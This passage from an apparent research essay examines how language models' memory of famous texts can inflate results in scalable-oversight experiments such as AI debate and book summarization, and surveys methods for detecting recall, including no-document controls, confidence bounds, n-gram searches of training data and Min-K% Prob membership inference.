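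- If it recalls both kinds equally often, the uplift is 17.5 points and the aid closes 59 percent of the gap.
- If it recalls only plot answers, the uplift is 13 points and the share is 44 percent.
- If it recalls only details, the uplift is 22 points and the share is 74 percent.

The unaided score is 65 percent in all three cases, so a tester can't use it to determine which one applies. Recall of the plot is the most likely case for a famous book. An aid that is best at explaining the plot would then look worse than it is, because the judge already knows the plot. The share of the gap closed can be wrong by 15 points in either direction, so it doesn't reliably correct for recall.

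### Does it matter what a debater knows?

Michael and colleagues considered GPT-4's recall harmless when the model was a debater, because debaters "are meant to be experts". Whether this is a good defense depends on what the experiment is supposed to show.

Debaters' recall of the story doesn't undermine the claim that debate helps an ignorant judge find the right answer, because that claim is about what a judge can learn from two people or models who know more, however they came to know it. A human debater who had read the story years earlier would be just as suitable. The judge must not know the story, and in 91 percent of the debates the human judges began with 45 to 55 percent confidence in each answer, which suggests that they didn't. Recall by the debaters is also acceptable if the aid will be used on subjects that its models have studied, since a model's background knowledge of chemistry,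 for example, is part of what makes it useful for checking an answer about chemistry.

Success on a famous novel doesn't show that the aid will work on new long documents, because a debater may remember the novel from training. With a contract written yesterday, the debater must get everything it knows about the contract by reading it. Checking quotations against the text prevents a debater from inventing evidence, but the debater can still use its memory to find the right page.

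*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, on code and logic problems, a critic helped a weaker judge only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. The study suggests testing for both conditions before using such a system. However, a critic could meet the first condition on well-known books because it remembers them, then have no advantage over the judge on a new document.

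The length of the document affects how much this matters. Michael and colleagues used stories averaging about 6,300 tokens, which fit easily into GPT-4's context window. Memory probably added little that the debater couldn't find by reading, so their results may carry over to new stories of that length. The same assumption would be hard to defend for a document as long as *The Count of Monte Cristo*.

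Debaters' knowledge of the texts can also confuse comparisons between models. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters led to more accurate judges, and Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. Larger models generally remember more text, so some of the difference between models could come from memory instead of debating skill. Memory can't explain the whole pattern, because Khan and colleagues also strengthened debaters by having one model write up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as the number of versions rose, although the model's knowledge of the stories stayed the same.

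## How published oversight experiments dealt with known texts

Wu and colleagues tested their book summaries mainly on books too new to be in GPT-3's training data. The later debate experiments used old science fiction stories, which may well have been in the models' training data, and hid the story from the judge. Each approach kept some recall out of the results, but neither could exclude all of it.

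### Summaries of new books

GPT-3 summarized a whole book by summarizing each section in at most 128 tokens, then combining these summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, until one was left. At each step, it also saw earlier summaries from the same level, so it had some idea of the story so far. People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two attempts.

The books for this training came from GPT-3's own training data, so the model had probably seen them before. For the main test on the 40 popular books from 2020, Wu and colleagues had the two readers of each book write their own summaries, then rate each other's and the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15 percent a 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

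These books could not have been in GPT-3's training data, but its summaries still included outside information. A reader noticed that the summary of one of them, *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, mentioned characters from the trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. In other summaries, the model added that Leia is Anakin Skywalker's daughter, which the passage didn't mention, and replaced a fictional actor with a real one.

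The researchers confirmed this by renaming many of the characters in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort. Where the text had "you-know-who", the model still wrote "Voldemort". It must have recalled the name, because the altered book called the character something else.

People noticed most of these additions because they contained errors. A correct addition, like the one about Leia, looks like careful reading, and someone who has read the whole book would have no reason to mark it down. Recall could therefore raise some ratings and lower others.

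A recent publication date also does not guarantee a new story. *Midnight Sun*, another of the 40 books, retells the 2005 bestseller *Twilight* from a different character's point of view, and at least three others are sequels or prequels to earlier novels. But most of the fiction told new stories about invented people. GPT-3 could not have recalled those plots, so recall probably did little to raise the books' ratings.

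### New nonfiction about old events

It is harder to be confident that GPT-3 didn't already know the material in the six nonfiction books. Their summaries ranked first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh and eleventh of the 40 by average rating. One was Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. The book was new, but journalists had been writing about its main events for years, and GPT-3 had surely learned about many of them.

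For Obama's memoir, the highest-rated summary from a model trained on human comparisons mentions the Affordable Care Act, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the killing of Osama bin Laden. A model could have produced that list from the author's name alone. The summary also describes Obama wondering whether other areas of government could match the unity behind the bin Laden raid, a detail more likely to come from the book. Another summary of the memoir never mentions that Obama had been president, so GPT-3 did not reliably use even the most obvious fact it knew about him.

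Wu and colleagues explain the high ratings differently, suggesting that fiction is harder to summarize. The model often confused characters, credited actions to the wrong person and lost track of flashbacks. A book without a plot avoids many of these problems. Isabel Wilkerson's *Caste*, the only book the readers considered non-narrative, had the second-highest ratings. The researchers acknowledge that this is not strong evidence.

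Both explanations fit the ranking, and the study did not test which one is right. It could have done so by having GPT-3 summarize each book from only the title and author, with the same readers rating the results. Comparing the nonfiction books with one another might also have helped. If familiarity mattered most, *Hidden Valley Road*, about one Colorado family, should have done worse than the memoir of a president.

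The question matters for the main result because so few summaries received high ratings. The best model wrote three summaries of each book, 120 in total, so 5 percent is only about six summaries. Eighteen of the 120 were of nonfiction books, and these could account for many of the highest ratings. Readers cannot tell from the published totals how many of the 6s depended on what GPT-3 already knew.

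### Two tests on older works

Wu and colleagues also tested their models on two collections of older works, and recall could have inflated both results. The first, BookSum, pairs books with human-written summaries and extends an earlier collection taken from CliffsNotes, a series of study guides. On one measure, ROUGE-1, which scores a summary by how many words it shares with the human version, the best GPT-3 model scored 43.2, compared with 39.5 for the best earlier system that wrote its own sentences.

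The researchers could not rule out overlap between BookSum and GPT-3's training data. After reading the intermediate summaries, they concluded that the results mostly reflected the structure of the book and not memorization. Reading them would probably reveal a model reciting a study guide. It is less likely to reveal a name or motive that the model remembered and added to one section's summary, because the structure would stay the same.

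A model with 175 billion parameters also scored higher than one with 6 billion trained in the same way, 41.5 compared with 36.8. Larger models usually write better summaries, but they also remember more text, and the study did not separate these effects.

The second collection was NarrativeQA, whose questions come from Wikipedia summaries of books and films. Here the researchers gave their summaries, as an aid, to UnifiedQA, a separate question-answering model, in place of the full text. They also ran UnifiedQA with no summary, to find the lowest score to expect, and with the original Wikipedia summary, to find the highest. This is close to the full trial of an aid described in the previous section, with a model as the judge.

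They then tried GPT-3 as the question-answering model. To their surprise, even with no summary, it beat the best published systems, which had used the full text, on every measure but one, and it came very close on that one. GPT-3 could already answer so many of the questions that using it would have made the test nearly useless for measuring what a summary adds.

Using UnifiedQA solved only part of this problem. The summaries still came from GPT-3, which had evidently learned a lot about these books and films in training. If it put a remembered fact into a summary, UnifiedQA could use that fact as easily as one from the text. The run with no summary would not reveal this, because it measures only what UnifiedQA can answer from its own training. Recall could therefore have made the summaries look more useful than they would be for a book GPT-3 had not seen, and the study provides no way to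 estimate by how much.

### Debates judged by people

The main debate experiments use the QuALITY stories from Project Gutenberg. Khan and colleagues note that most of these stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so their human judges were unlikely to have read them. Each question has four possible answers, and the experimenters usually keep only the correct one and the wrong one that readers considered most tempting.

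Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first two experiments on debate in 2022, one with a single turn of debate and one with two. Neither significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to Kenton and colleagues. People were both the debaters and the judges, so a model's recall could not have hidden a benefit.

Michael and colleagues were more successful. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to serve as debaters and judges. The judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). In debates, the judges saw only 3.5 percent of the story on average.

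Before the debates, the judges gave each answer a probability between 35 and 65 percent in 97 percent of cases, so they do not seem to have known the stories. Each person could judge only one question about any story, so a judge could not learn the plot from one debate and use it in the next. The debaters were people who had read the story for the experiment, so recall by a language model could not have inflated these results.

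However, a judge who states a probability of 50 percent could still be right more than half of the time. When Khan and colleagues later gave people just the question and two answers, they were right 60 percent of the time, probably because the wording of the answers hints at which one is correct. If the judges in the earlier study could guess that well, the debates improved their accuracy by 24 points, not the 34 that a 50 percent starting point suggests.

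Michael and colleagues also had GPT-4 argue before human judges. The judges were right in 78 percent of these debates and 80 percent of the consultancies. GPT-4 had the story in its context window, and the story was probably in its training data too, but there is little sign that this made it a better debater. In each round, it quoted less than half as much new material as the human debaters. In debates, 35 percent of the text it quoted was repeated from earlier quotes, compared with 3 percent for people.

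### Model judges and the unaided run

Recall is much harder to rule out when the judge is a model instead of a human. Ansh Radhakrishnan used a model judge in a 2023 progress report on Anthropic's debate research, which tested single-turn debate and had results that Kenton and colleagues call promising. He also trained the judge for the task. Even if the original model did not know the stories, the judge may learn a plot from one debate and use it to answer another question, unless the training and test questions come from different stories.

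Khan and colleagues had judges answer with only the question and the two options, partly to check whether the dataset had been in a model's training data. They also tested judges with a consultant and with a debate. The table gives the scores of the strongest model judge, GPT-4-Turbo, and of the human judges.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
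| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

The last human score comes from the original readers of QuALITY's hard questions. It is probably too low for this experiment, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly.

GPT-4-Turbo did no better than guessing when it had only the question, without the story or a debate, so the check found no sign of contamination. The check covers memorized answers as well as memorized stories. QuALITY has been public since 2021, and a judge that had learned the correct answers in training would have scored well above 50 percent from the question alone.

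The wrong answers do not seem to have been misleading enough to push a judge with no knowledge below 50 percent, since people scored 60 percent on questions chosen by the same rules. If they had been, a score of 48 percent might have reflected some recall.

The 48 percent figure appears to come from only 47 questions, too few to rule out a modest amount of recall. A larger run with 400 questions gives some reassurance. In that run, debate closed about 60 percent of the gap between a judge without the story and a judge with it. If accuracy with a debate and with the story was about the same as in the table, the judge with neither must have scored close to 50 percent in the larger run too.

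The unaided run cannot detect cued recall, but the consultancy results can help, although Khan and colleagues did not use them this way. A consultant also quotes from the story, and the word limits gave each consultant the same total space as a pair of debaters. If these quotations had reminded GPT-4-Turbo of many answers, it should have done well in consultancies, but it scored only 54 percent.

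A rough calculation shows how little recall this leaves room for. The consultant argues for the right answer half of the time, so a judge that remembers nothing and always believes the consultant scores 50 percent. Suppose quotations remind the judge of a share c of the answers and it scores 50 percent on the rest. Then

c + (1 − c) × 0.50 = 0.54,

so c is 0.08. With the same amount of cued recall in debates, GPT-4-Turbo would have scored about 74 percent without it instead of 76. Recall would then explain only about 2 of the 28 points that it gained from debate.

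The true figure could be higher if consultants talked the judge out of answers it remembered. But recall probably did not inflate the benefit of debate by much, because people also gained 28 points from debate and had almost certainly never read the stories. The exact match is partly luck, since the unaided human score comes from a different set of 24 questions.

GPT-4-Turbo's score with the story is less certain, because the full text could have cued its memory and the experiment could not have detected this.

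Another result may depend on recall. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. It became about as accurate as Claude 2.1 when the examples gave only the correct answer, but less accurate when it had to imitate the human judges' reasoning. Khan and colleagues think this kind of deliberation is difficult for models.

However, QuALITY's training set supplied 59 percent of the questions in the human debates and all 400 in the larger run. If the new judge's test included the same stories, the judge may have learned some of the plots or answers and not just how to judge a debate. Recalling them could have inflated the improvement from training.

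### Comparing judges of different strength

Kenton and colleagues drew their tests from the same 400 QuALITY questions. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Each judge also answered questions both without the article and with the full text.

The paper charts each judge's results on QuALITY but discusses them only as part of a group of three tasks in which the judge cannot see an article. On these tasks, all four judges did best when given the full article. Every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with a debate than when answering without the article. Recall of the texts probably doesn't explain that exception, because Gemma 7B was the weakest of the four models. Kenton and colleagues think it was too weak to learn much from the debates.

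The results for the group are hard to apply to QuALITY because the tasks differ so much. One task, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The researchers expect models to know far more about these questions than about the QuALITY stories, and they warn that models may not need the article to answer. If the judge answered BoolQ questions from memory, the measured benefit of debate would be smaller for the whole group.

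Stronger judges were generally more accurate in every condition. They may have reasoned better, guessed better or known more. Their unaided scores on QuALITY are the best available check for a difference in knowledge. A score well above 50 percent would suggest either recall or answers that are easy to guess. A score near 50 percent would be about as much evidence against either as GPT-4-Turbo's score is.

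In comparisons like these, even partial recall can change how large the benefit of debate appears to be. It will seldom make debate look better than consultancy if debate is actually worse. The ranking can reasonably be defended on the grounds that the same judge takes part in every condition, and that scores well below 100 percent show the judge does not remember every answer.

The defense is weakest when an experiment finds no benefit. Kenton and colleagues found that, on tasks without a hidden article, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better with debate than when answering directly. Such a result may mean that debate doesn't help, or that the judge already knew most of what the debaters could tell it.

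### Newer judges on the same stories

These unaided scores come from models released in 2023 and early 2024 and may not hold for later ones, which often memorize more text. Later models may also have learned about the stories from the debate experiments. Michael and colleagues published their debates as a dataset for training models, including quotations from the stories and arguments about which answer is right. A model trained on this dataset might recognize a question even if it had never learned the story.

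*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also used QuALITY, with a debate setup modeled on that of Kenton and colleagues. It measured how debate success changes as the judge and the debaters become more capable. Judges and debaters showed similar trends on QuALITY and on a set of logic problems. On BoolQ, performance was mostly flat for both, possibly because the judges could answer the questions from memory, whatever the debaters argued. But BoolQ articles are also short, so the questions may just have been easy.

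The QuALITY trend may also arise because more capable judges are better at spotting weak arguments, because they remember more stories, or both. The success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, so a reader would need every judge's score on the same questions without the story before treating the trend as evidence about oversight. It is uncertain whether current models would still score close to 50 percent without the story.

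Some recent studies do not hide a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares each judge's accuracy before and after the debate, and argues that this controls for anything the judge had already learned. The comparison does control for answers the judge can recall at the start, but not for answers it recalls only when the debate prompts it (cued recall).

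Judges' gains are also difficult to compare when the judges start with different amounts of knowledge. In this study, human judges improved from 41 to 58 percent, while GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent. People gained about three times as many points, but they also had far more wrong answers to correct. As a share of initial errors, GPT-5.2 gained more from debate than people did, at 37 percent compared with 28 percent.

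## Checking what can be answered without the document

GPT-4-Turbo's score of 48 percent without the story came from a no-document control, the easiest check for recall. A single run can't show whether the model got its right answers by remembering the text, reasoning from general knowledge or picking the option that sounded best. Several runs that each add or withhold one thing can narrow this down.

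### Five runs and what they isolate

| What the model gets | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| The question, with any answer options | Memory, general knowledge and guessing combined |
| The same, plus the title and author | Whether the model knows more once it can identify the text |
| The answer options alone | Whether the options give the answer away |
| The question and a wrong document of equal length | Whether a long prompt changes the model's answers, whatever the text contains |
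| For a debate, the quotations without the arguments | What the quotations contribute, as evidence or as reminders |

The title matters because many questions about a novel don't name it. A model can't recall the answer to "Who delivers the letter?" without knowing which book the question is about. If the score jumps when the tester adds the title, the most likely reason is recall. But a title can also help a model that has never seen the book. It could guess, for example, that a scene in *Murder on the Orient Express* takes place on a train. Running the same comparison on a few new novels shows how much a title helps when the model can't know the plot.

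When the model sees only the answer options, any score above chance must come from something in them. The right option may be longer than the others, for example, or more carefully worded. Options that contain characters' names can also prompt the model to recall the text, so the score can reflect memory as well as badly written options.

Testing the model with a wrong document as long as the right one controls for the effects of having a long input. A model with no document may decline to answer, and a model with a very long one may stop following instructions. In *SagaScale*, a test on full-length novels, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often ignored a simple formatting instruction when the input was long. The wrong document should be one the model doesn't know, and the instructions must require an answer, because a careful model will notice that the text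 is about something else. The difference in scores between the right and wrong documents then reflects what the right one contains, including anything that reminds the model of what it already knew.

Khan and colleagues tried the last run in the table, but their judge may have scored high either because the quotations provided evidence or because they reminded it of a story it already knew. Another run could help separate these explanations by giving the judge the same number of genuine quotations from the same story that have no bearing on the question. If these also raise the judge's score, recall is the most likely explanation.

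Small choices in the setup can affect all these runs. For *NovelQA*, a test on 89 novels, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) put all the questions about a book into one prompt to save money. One question can then mention an event that answers another, or help the model remember the plot. It is safer to ask each question in its own prompt, shuffle the options, require an answer and count refusals separately from mistakes.

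### Published scores

Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023) tested models on the questions alone in *LongBench*, a collection of long-document tests. They scored most answers by F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the official one, on a scale of 0 to 100. On NarrativeQA, GPT-3.5 scored 4.7 without the story and 23.6 with it. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, it scored 28.9 without the articles, about three-quarters of the 37.7 it scored with them. Bai and colleagues point out that Wikipedia is a common source of training text.

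The seemingly reassuring NarrativeQA result is hard to reconcile with the earlier book-summary study, in which GPT-3 answered many questions from that dataset without any summary. The *LongBench* run could have missed recall because the model got the question without the title, and because F1 gives almost no credit to a long reply, such as an explanation that the model needs more context.

*LongBench v2*, by Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024), has 503 questions with four options each, so random guessing should score 25 percent. Without the documents, five models scored between 26 and 33 percent, and Bai and colleagues describe most of these results as comparable to guessing. Always choosing option C would have scored about 30 percent, and GPT-4o's 33.1 percent, the highest of the five, is not clearly better than that.

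The average also hides differences between tasks. On questions about a single document, GPT-4o scored 40 percent without the document and only 48.6 percent with it. Bai and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the novels, other documents and code repositories in training.

The scores in *NovelQA* were higher still. GPT-4 answered 60.9 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly when given the novel's title but not its text, and 71.8 percent when given the text. When it had to write its own answers, it scored 34.3 percent without the text and 46.9 percent with it.

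Comparing the two formats gives some idea of how much the options helped. If GPT-4 could answer some questions and guessed the rest with a one-in-four chance, its score of 60.9 percent means that it could answer (60.9 − 25)/75, or 48 percent. That is 14 points more than it answered correctly without options, so the options must have helped it retrieve some answers or made some wrong ones easy to rule out. Claude 2.1 shows almost the same gap, with 36 percent by this calculation and 22 percent when it wrote its own answers, even though GPT-4 might have had an advantage in identifying the wrong options, having written them.

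Newer models can answer many questions about novels without being given the text. For *SagaScale*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 11,584 questions about 103 novels from encyclopedia pages and passages of the books. Du and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the questions without the novels, and dropped every question that any of the four answered correctly. This filter removed most of the original set, and only 1,124 questions remained after it and two other filters. As with NarrativeQA, basing the questions on an encyclopedia's summaries probably made them easier to answer from memory.

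On the remaining questions, the best score without the book was 11.7 percent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter had already removed the questions that models could answer without it. *RECON* (2026), a test of how AI agents combine information from long case files, acknowledges the same bias in its results. It tried 1,604 questions on GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and flagged those that at least two of the models answered correctly without the file. It describes the models' scores on the 1,414 questions in its final set as a lower bound that the selection has reduced.

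In *MGAL*, twelve models averaged 31 percent without the documents, and a good part of that score may instead come from sensible guessing. Questions about common sense or general policy remained fairly easy, whereas questions about details did not. For example, one document described two obstacles, educational and financial, but a model without it answered that there were "many".

### How much recall a score near chance can hide

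The 48 percent in the study by Khan and colleagues shows how to turn such a score into a limit on recall. Suppose the judge recalls a share r of the answers and guesses the others correctly at a rate g. Its score without the document is then

x = r + (1 − r)g, so r = (x − g)/(1 − g).

With x at 0.48 and g at 0.50, r comes out slightly below zero, so there is no sign of recall. But the score could be low by chance. If GPT-4-Turbo scored 48 percent on the larger set of 400 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval would be

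0.48 ± 1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52/400) = 0.48 ± 0.049,

or about 43 to 53 percent. Putting the upper end into the formula gives (0.529 − 0.50)/0.50, so recall would cover at most about 6 percent of the questions. With only 47 questions, which is the likelier number, the interval runs from 34 to 62 percent and the limit rises to 25 percent.

Both limits assume that guesses succeed half of the time, which isn't guaranteed even with two options. The remaining wrong answer was the most tempting one, so a judge that picks whichever answer sounds more plausible could be wrong more often than right. If its guesses succeed only 40 percent of the time, the limit on recall for 400 questions becomes (0.529 − 0.40)/0.60, or about 21 percent, which is more than three times as high.

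Recall and lucky guesses raise the no-document score in the same way, so a tester has to estimate the guessing rate separately. One estimate comes from people who haven't read the stories, but a model may guess differently from them. Putting their 60 percent into the formula with GPT-4-Turbo's score of 48 percent gives a recall of −30 percent, which is impossible, so either GPT-4-Turbo guessed worse than people did or the small samples distorted the scores.

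It is better to measure the guessing rate on the same model. The tester can follow the same rules to write new questions about documents the model can't have seen, then ask the model those questions without showing it the documents. This estimate has its own margin of error, so if the model got half of 400 such questions right, the limit on recall in the example would rise from 6 to about 10 percent.

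Asking every question twice, with the options in both orders, also helps. A model that always picks the first option will then score exactly 50 percent. If it picks the same answer both times, its choice depends on something other than the order, which may be memory of the text or just the wording of the options.

Other features of the test affect how tight the limit can be:

- To bring the limit down to 5 percent with two options, a tester would need about 1,540 questions, even if the model scored exactly 50 percent and the guessing rate was known.
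- Four options are more informative than two. With 400 questions and a score exactly at chance, two options can rule out recall above about 10 percent, and four can rule out recall above about 6 percent. QuALITY has four options, so the debate experiments gave up some precision by keeping two.
- Questions about the same story are not independent. Khan and colleagues allowed up to five per story, and a judge that remembers a story may get all five right. The true interval is therefore somewhat wider than the formula suggests.

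Raw scores are also hard to compare between tests because chance levels differ. *PRELUDE* reports that GPT-4o scored from 36 to 80 percent on several long-document tests without the text. By the paper's measure of how much room each test leaves for improvement beyond memory, a test on which GPT-4o scored 56 percent left more room than the one on which it scored 36.

### Refusals and reminders

Refusals can lower a model's score and so understate how much it has memorized. In *LongBench v2*, GLM-4-Plus and Llama 3.1 8B were asked 33 questions about structured data, such as large tables, without access to the data. Each model answered two correctly (6.1 percent), while random guessing would get about eight right. The most likely explanation is that the models often didn't choose an option. Bai and colleagues also publish adjusted scores that give a quarter of a point for each invalid reply.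 This adjustment is reasonable if the model would otherwise have guessed at random, but too small if it could have answered correctly.

The instructions can cause the same problem. *RECON* told its models to abstain unless they were confident and counted abstentions as failures, so it missed vague memories that might be enough to choose between two options later. It also removed a question only if at least two of the three models answered correctly, which misses more. If each model independently recalled 30 percent of the answers, the filter would catch only 22 percent of the questions, and each model would still recall 19 percent of the rest. Real models tend to remember the same popular facts, so the actual share is probably smaller. *SagaScale* avoids this weakness by removing a question if any one of four models answers correctly, but this discards more questions that a model merely guessed.

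A model may also have memorized text that its ordinary replies don't show. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that, after further training, models reproduced between 2.5 and 10.8 times as large a share of a book as an ordinary version of GPT-4o did. These figures depend on the five-word matches that Cooper criticized, so the size of the increase is doubtful, but an increase is plausible because commercial models often refuse to recite books.

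Cued recall, where the text prompts a model to remember what it already knows, is harder to detect because the control removes the text that might prompt it. The filter in *SagaScale* in a sense selects for cued recall, because it keeps questions that four models couldn't answer without the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6 percent on these questions with the full novels, but we can't tell from the filter how much of that score came from reading.

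*NovelQA* happens to contain a rough test of cued recall. The novels averaged more than 200,000 tokens, but GPT-4 could take in only 128,000, so Wang and colleagues cut off the ends. On questions whose evidence lay beyond the first 100,000 tokens, much of which GPT-4 never received, it scored 59.2 percent with options and 32 percent without. With no text at all, it scored about the same on the full set of questions, at 60.9 and 34.3 percent. Having the first half of a novel apparently did little to help GPT-4 recall the second. The comparison isn't exact, because questions about later events may be harder to answer from memory, in which case some cued recall could have offset that difficulty.

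### Subtracting the no-document score

In *LongBench*, Bai and colleagues suggest subtracting a model's score without the document from its score with it, and using the difference to indicate how well the model understands long texts. This removes recalled answers from the total, but the difference isn't a reliable measure of reading ability. Two hypothetical models, both right 25 percent of the time when they guess, illustrate the problem.

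The first model reads well. On unfamiliar documents, it gets 80 percent right with the text and 25 percent without it, so reading adds 55 points. On a known document, it recalls 40 percent of the answers with or without the text. It then scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 88 percent with the document and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55 percent without it. The difference is only 33 points because recall shrinks the measured benefit of reading, just as it shrinks uplift.

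The second model reads poorly and gets 40 percent right on unfamiliar documents, 15 points more than it would get by guessing. It recalls nothing without the text, but seeing the text lets it recall 30 percent of the answers. It scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 58 percent with the document and 25 percent without it. The difference is again 33 points, so subtracting one score from the other makes the two models look equally good at reading.

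Dividing the difference by the share of questions the model got wrong without the document corrects the first error. For the good reader, 33/45 is 73 percent, the same as (80 − 25)/75 on unfamiliar documents. For the poor reader, the result is 33/75, or 44 percent, but the true figure is 20 percent. The correction works only if the model recalls the same answers in both runs and is no more likely to recall answers to easy questions than to hard ones.

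It changes the ranking of the models in *NovelQA*. These are the multiple-choice results.

| Model | Without the novel | With the novel | Difference | Difference as a share of the questions missed without the novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 71.8% | 11 points | 28% |
| Claude 2.1 | 51.8% | 66.8% | 15 points | 31% |
| InternLM2 20B | 33.1% | 49.2% | 16 points | 24% |
| InternLM2 7B | 33.6% | 43.5% | 10 points | 15% |

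The corrected figures are more believable than those from simple subtraction, which make InternLM2 20B, a much weaker model than GPT-4, the best reader of the four and GPT-4 only slightly better than the smallest. But the corrected figures probably still understate GPT-4's ability, because it never received the ends of the longer novels. It scored 83.2 percent on questions with evidence in the first 100,000 tokens. If its score without the text was the same for those questions as for the rest, having the relevant passage raised its score by about 22 points, twice the overall difference.

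Cutting text from documents can even make a model seem unable to use them at all. In *LongBench*, Llama 2 scored 25.5 without the articles and 25.4 with them on HotpotQA, another set of questions based on Wikipedia. But its context window held only about 4,000 tokens, and the articles averaged more than 9,000 words, so the test left out the middle. Its score rose to 34.7 when Bai and colleagues instead gave it the seven passages that a search tool ranked most relevant.

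Refusals lower the score without the document and so make the document seem more helpful than it is. In *LongBench v2*, GLM-4-Plus scored 48.5 percent with the structured data and 6.1 percent without it, a difference of 42 points. If it had guessed instead of declining to answer, it would have scored around 25 percent without the data, and the difference would have been about 24 points.

A tester can avoid some of these problems by comparing the runs question by question. The best evidence that the model read the document is a question it answers correctly only when given the document. Questions it answers correctly in both runs provide little evidence either way. Dropping these questions, as *SagaScale* does, gives a cleaner score but changes what is tested. The remaining questions are mostly about details that few people have written about, so the score may not tell us much about how well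 the model follows a novel's main plot.

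## Checking whether a model has learned the text

A no-document run shows which questions a model can answer without the text, but not what it would remember after seeing a page of it. A tester can also check whether the model has learned the document without using the questions. The method depends on what the developer has released. A few developers publish their training data, so a tester can search it for the document. Others release only the model's parameters, which a tester can use to calculate the probability the model gives to each token of a text. With most commercial models, a tester can only send prompts and read the replies.

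### Searching the training data

The standard search looks for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Thirteen words is a common choice, because two writers seldom produce the same thirteen words in a row by chance. A document of m words contains m − 12 of these runs, and the overlap is the share of them that occur somewhere in the training data:

overlap = (13-grams of the document that occur in the training data) / (m − 12).

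Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, needed texts that OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, had not been trained on. The institute publishes the model's training data, so they could search all of it with a tool called infini-gram. The tool sorts every position in the data by the words that follow it, so a program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. They kept only texts with an overlap below 20 percent, and the average overlap was 5.3 percent.

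The audit in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applies a stricter rule to short test questions. It strips out punctuation, flags every question that shares even one 13-gram with the training data, and scores the models again without the flagged questions. That rule would reject almost any novel, since one quoted Bible verse is enough for a match, so the overall share of matching text is a more useful measure for books.

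Even text that a model never trained on overlaps somewhat with its training data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) searched the training data for shorter runs of seven words. On average, they found 32.5 percent of the runs from unseen Wikipedia articles and 39.3 percent of those from unseen scientific papers. A tester should therefore run the same search on a few documents that are certainly new, to find the normal level of overlap.

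A low overlap can be misleading too. A 100-word passage has 88 13-grams, but changing every thirteenth word, seven words in all, removes every match. A translation or a chapter summary on a study site may not match at all, although either would teach a model what happens in the book. Searching for the title together with the names of two or three characters would find many of these texts.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much reworded material the usual filters miss. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items with the same content as a test question in different words. They call training on these duplicates soft contamination. They searched all of the later-stage training data of Olmo 3, a newer model from the same institute, and a 1 percent sample of the rest of its training data.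 They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A language model then judged the closest matches.

Every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. A 13-gram filter removed 6.1 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1 percent of the MBPP duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of either set, and all the filters together removed 10.9 percent for CodeForces and 0.6 percent for MBPP.

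Short programming problems are probably close to the worst case, because thousands of people have written the same small function. The researchers found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems written as invented stories. A question about a minor character in an obscure novel should be more like MuSR, but the main plot of a famous novel has been retold at least as often as any programming exercise has been solved.

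Search tools that tolerate small changes in wording can help. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 test questions that only such a "soft" search flagged, and manual checks confirmed that several had the same content as a training text. Exact searches are still worth running. Spiesberger and colleagues found about half of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's training data, even though the developers had filtered that data. The developers have since corrected the mistake, which outsiders could hardly have found if the data had been secret.

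### Measuring how probable the text is

Membership inference means estimating from a model's behavior whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest approach is to measure how well the model predicts the text, but plain or repetitive writing is easy to predict even if it is new. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore look only at the tokens the model predicts worst. Their method, Min-K% Prob, relies on the idea that even these tokens are easier to predict for a model that has trained on the text.

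For a text x with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, let S be the k percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities. The score is their average log-probability:

Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/|S|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in S.

Here p is the probability the model gives a token after reading everything before it. The researchers set k to 20 after trying several values.

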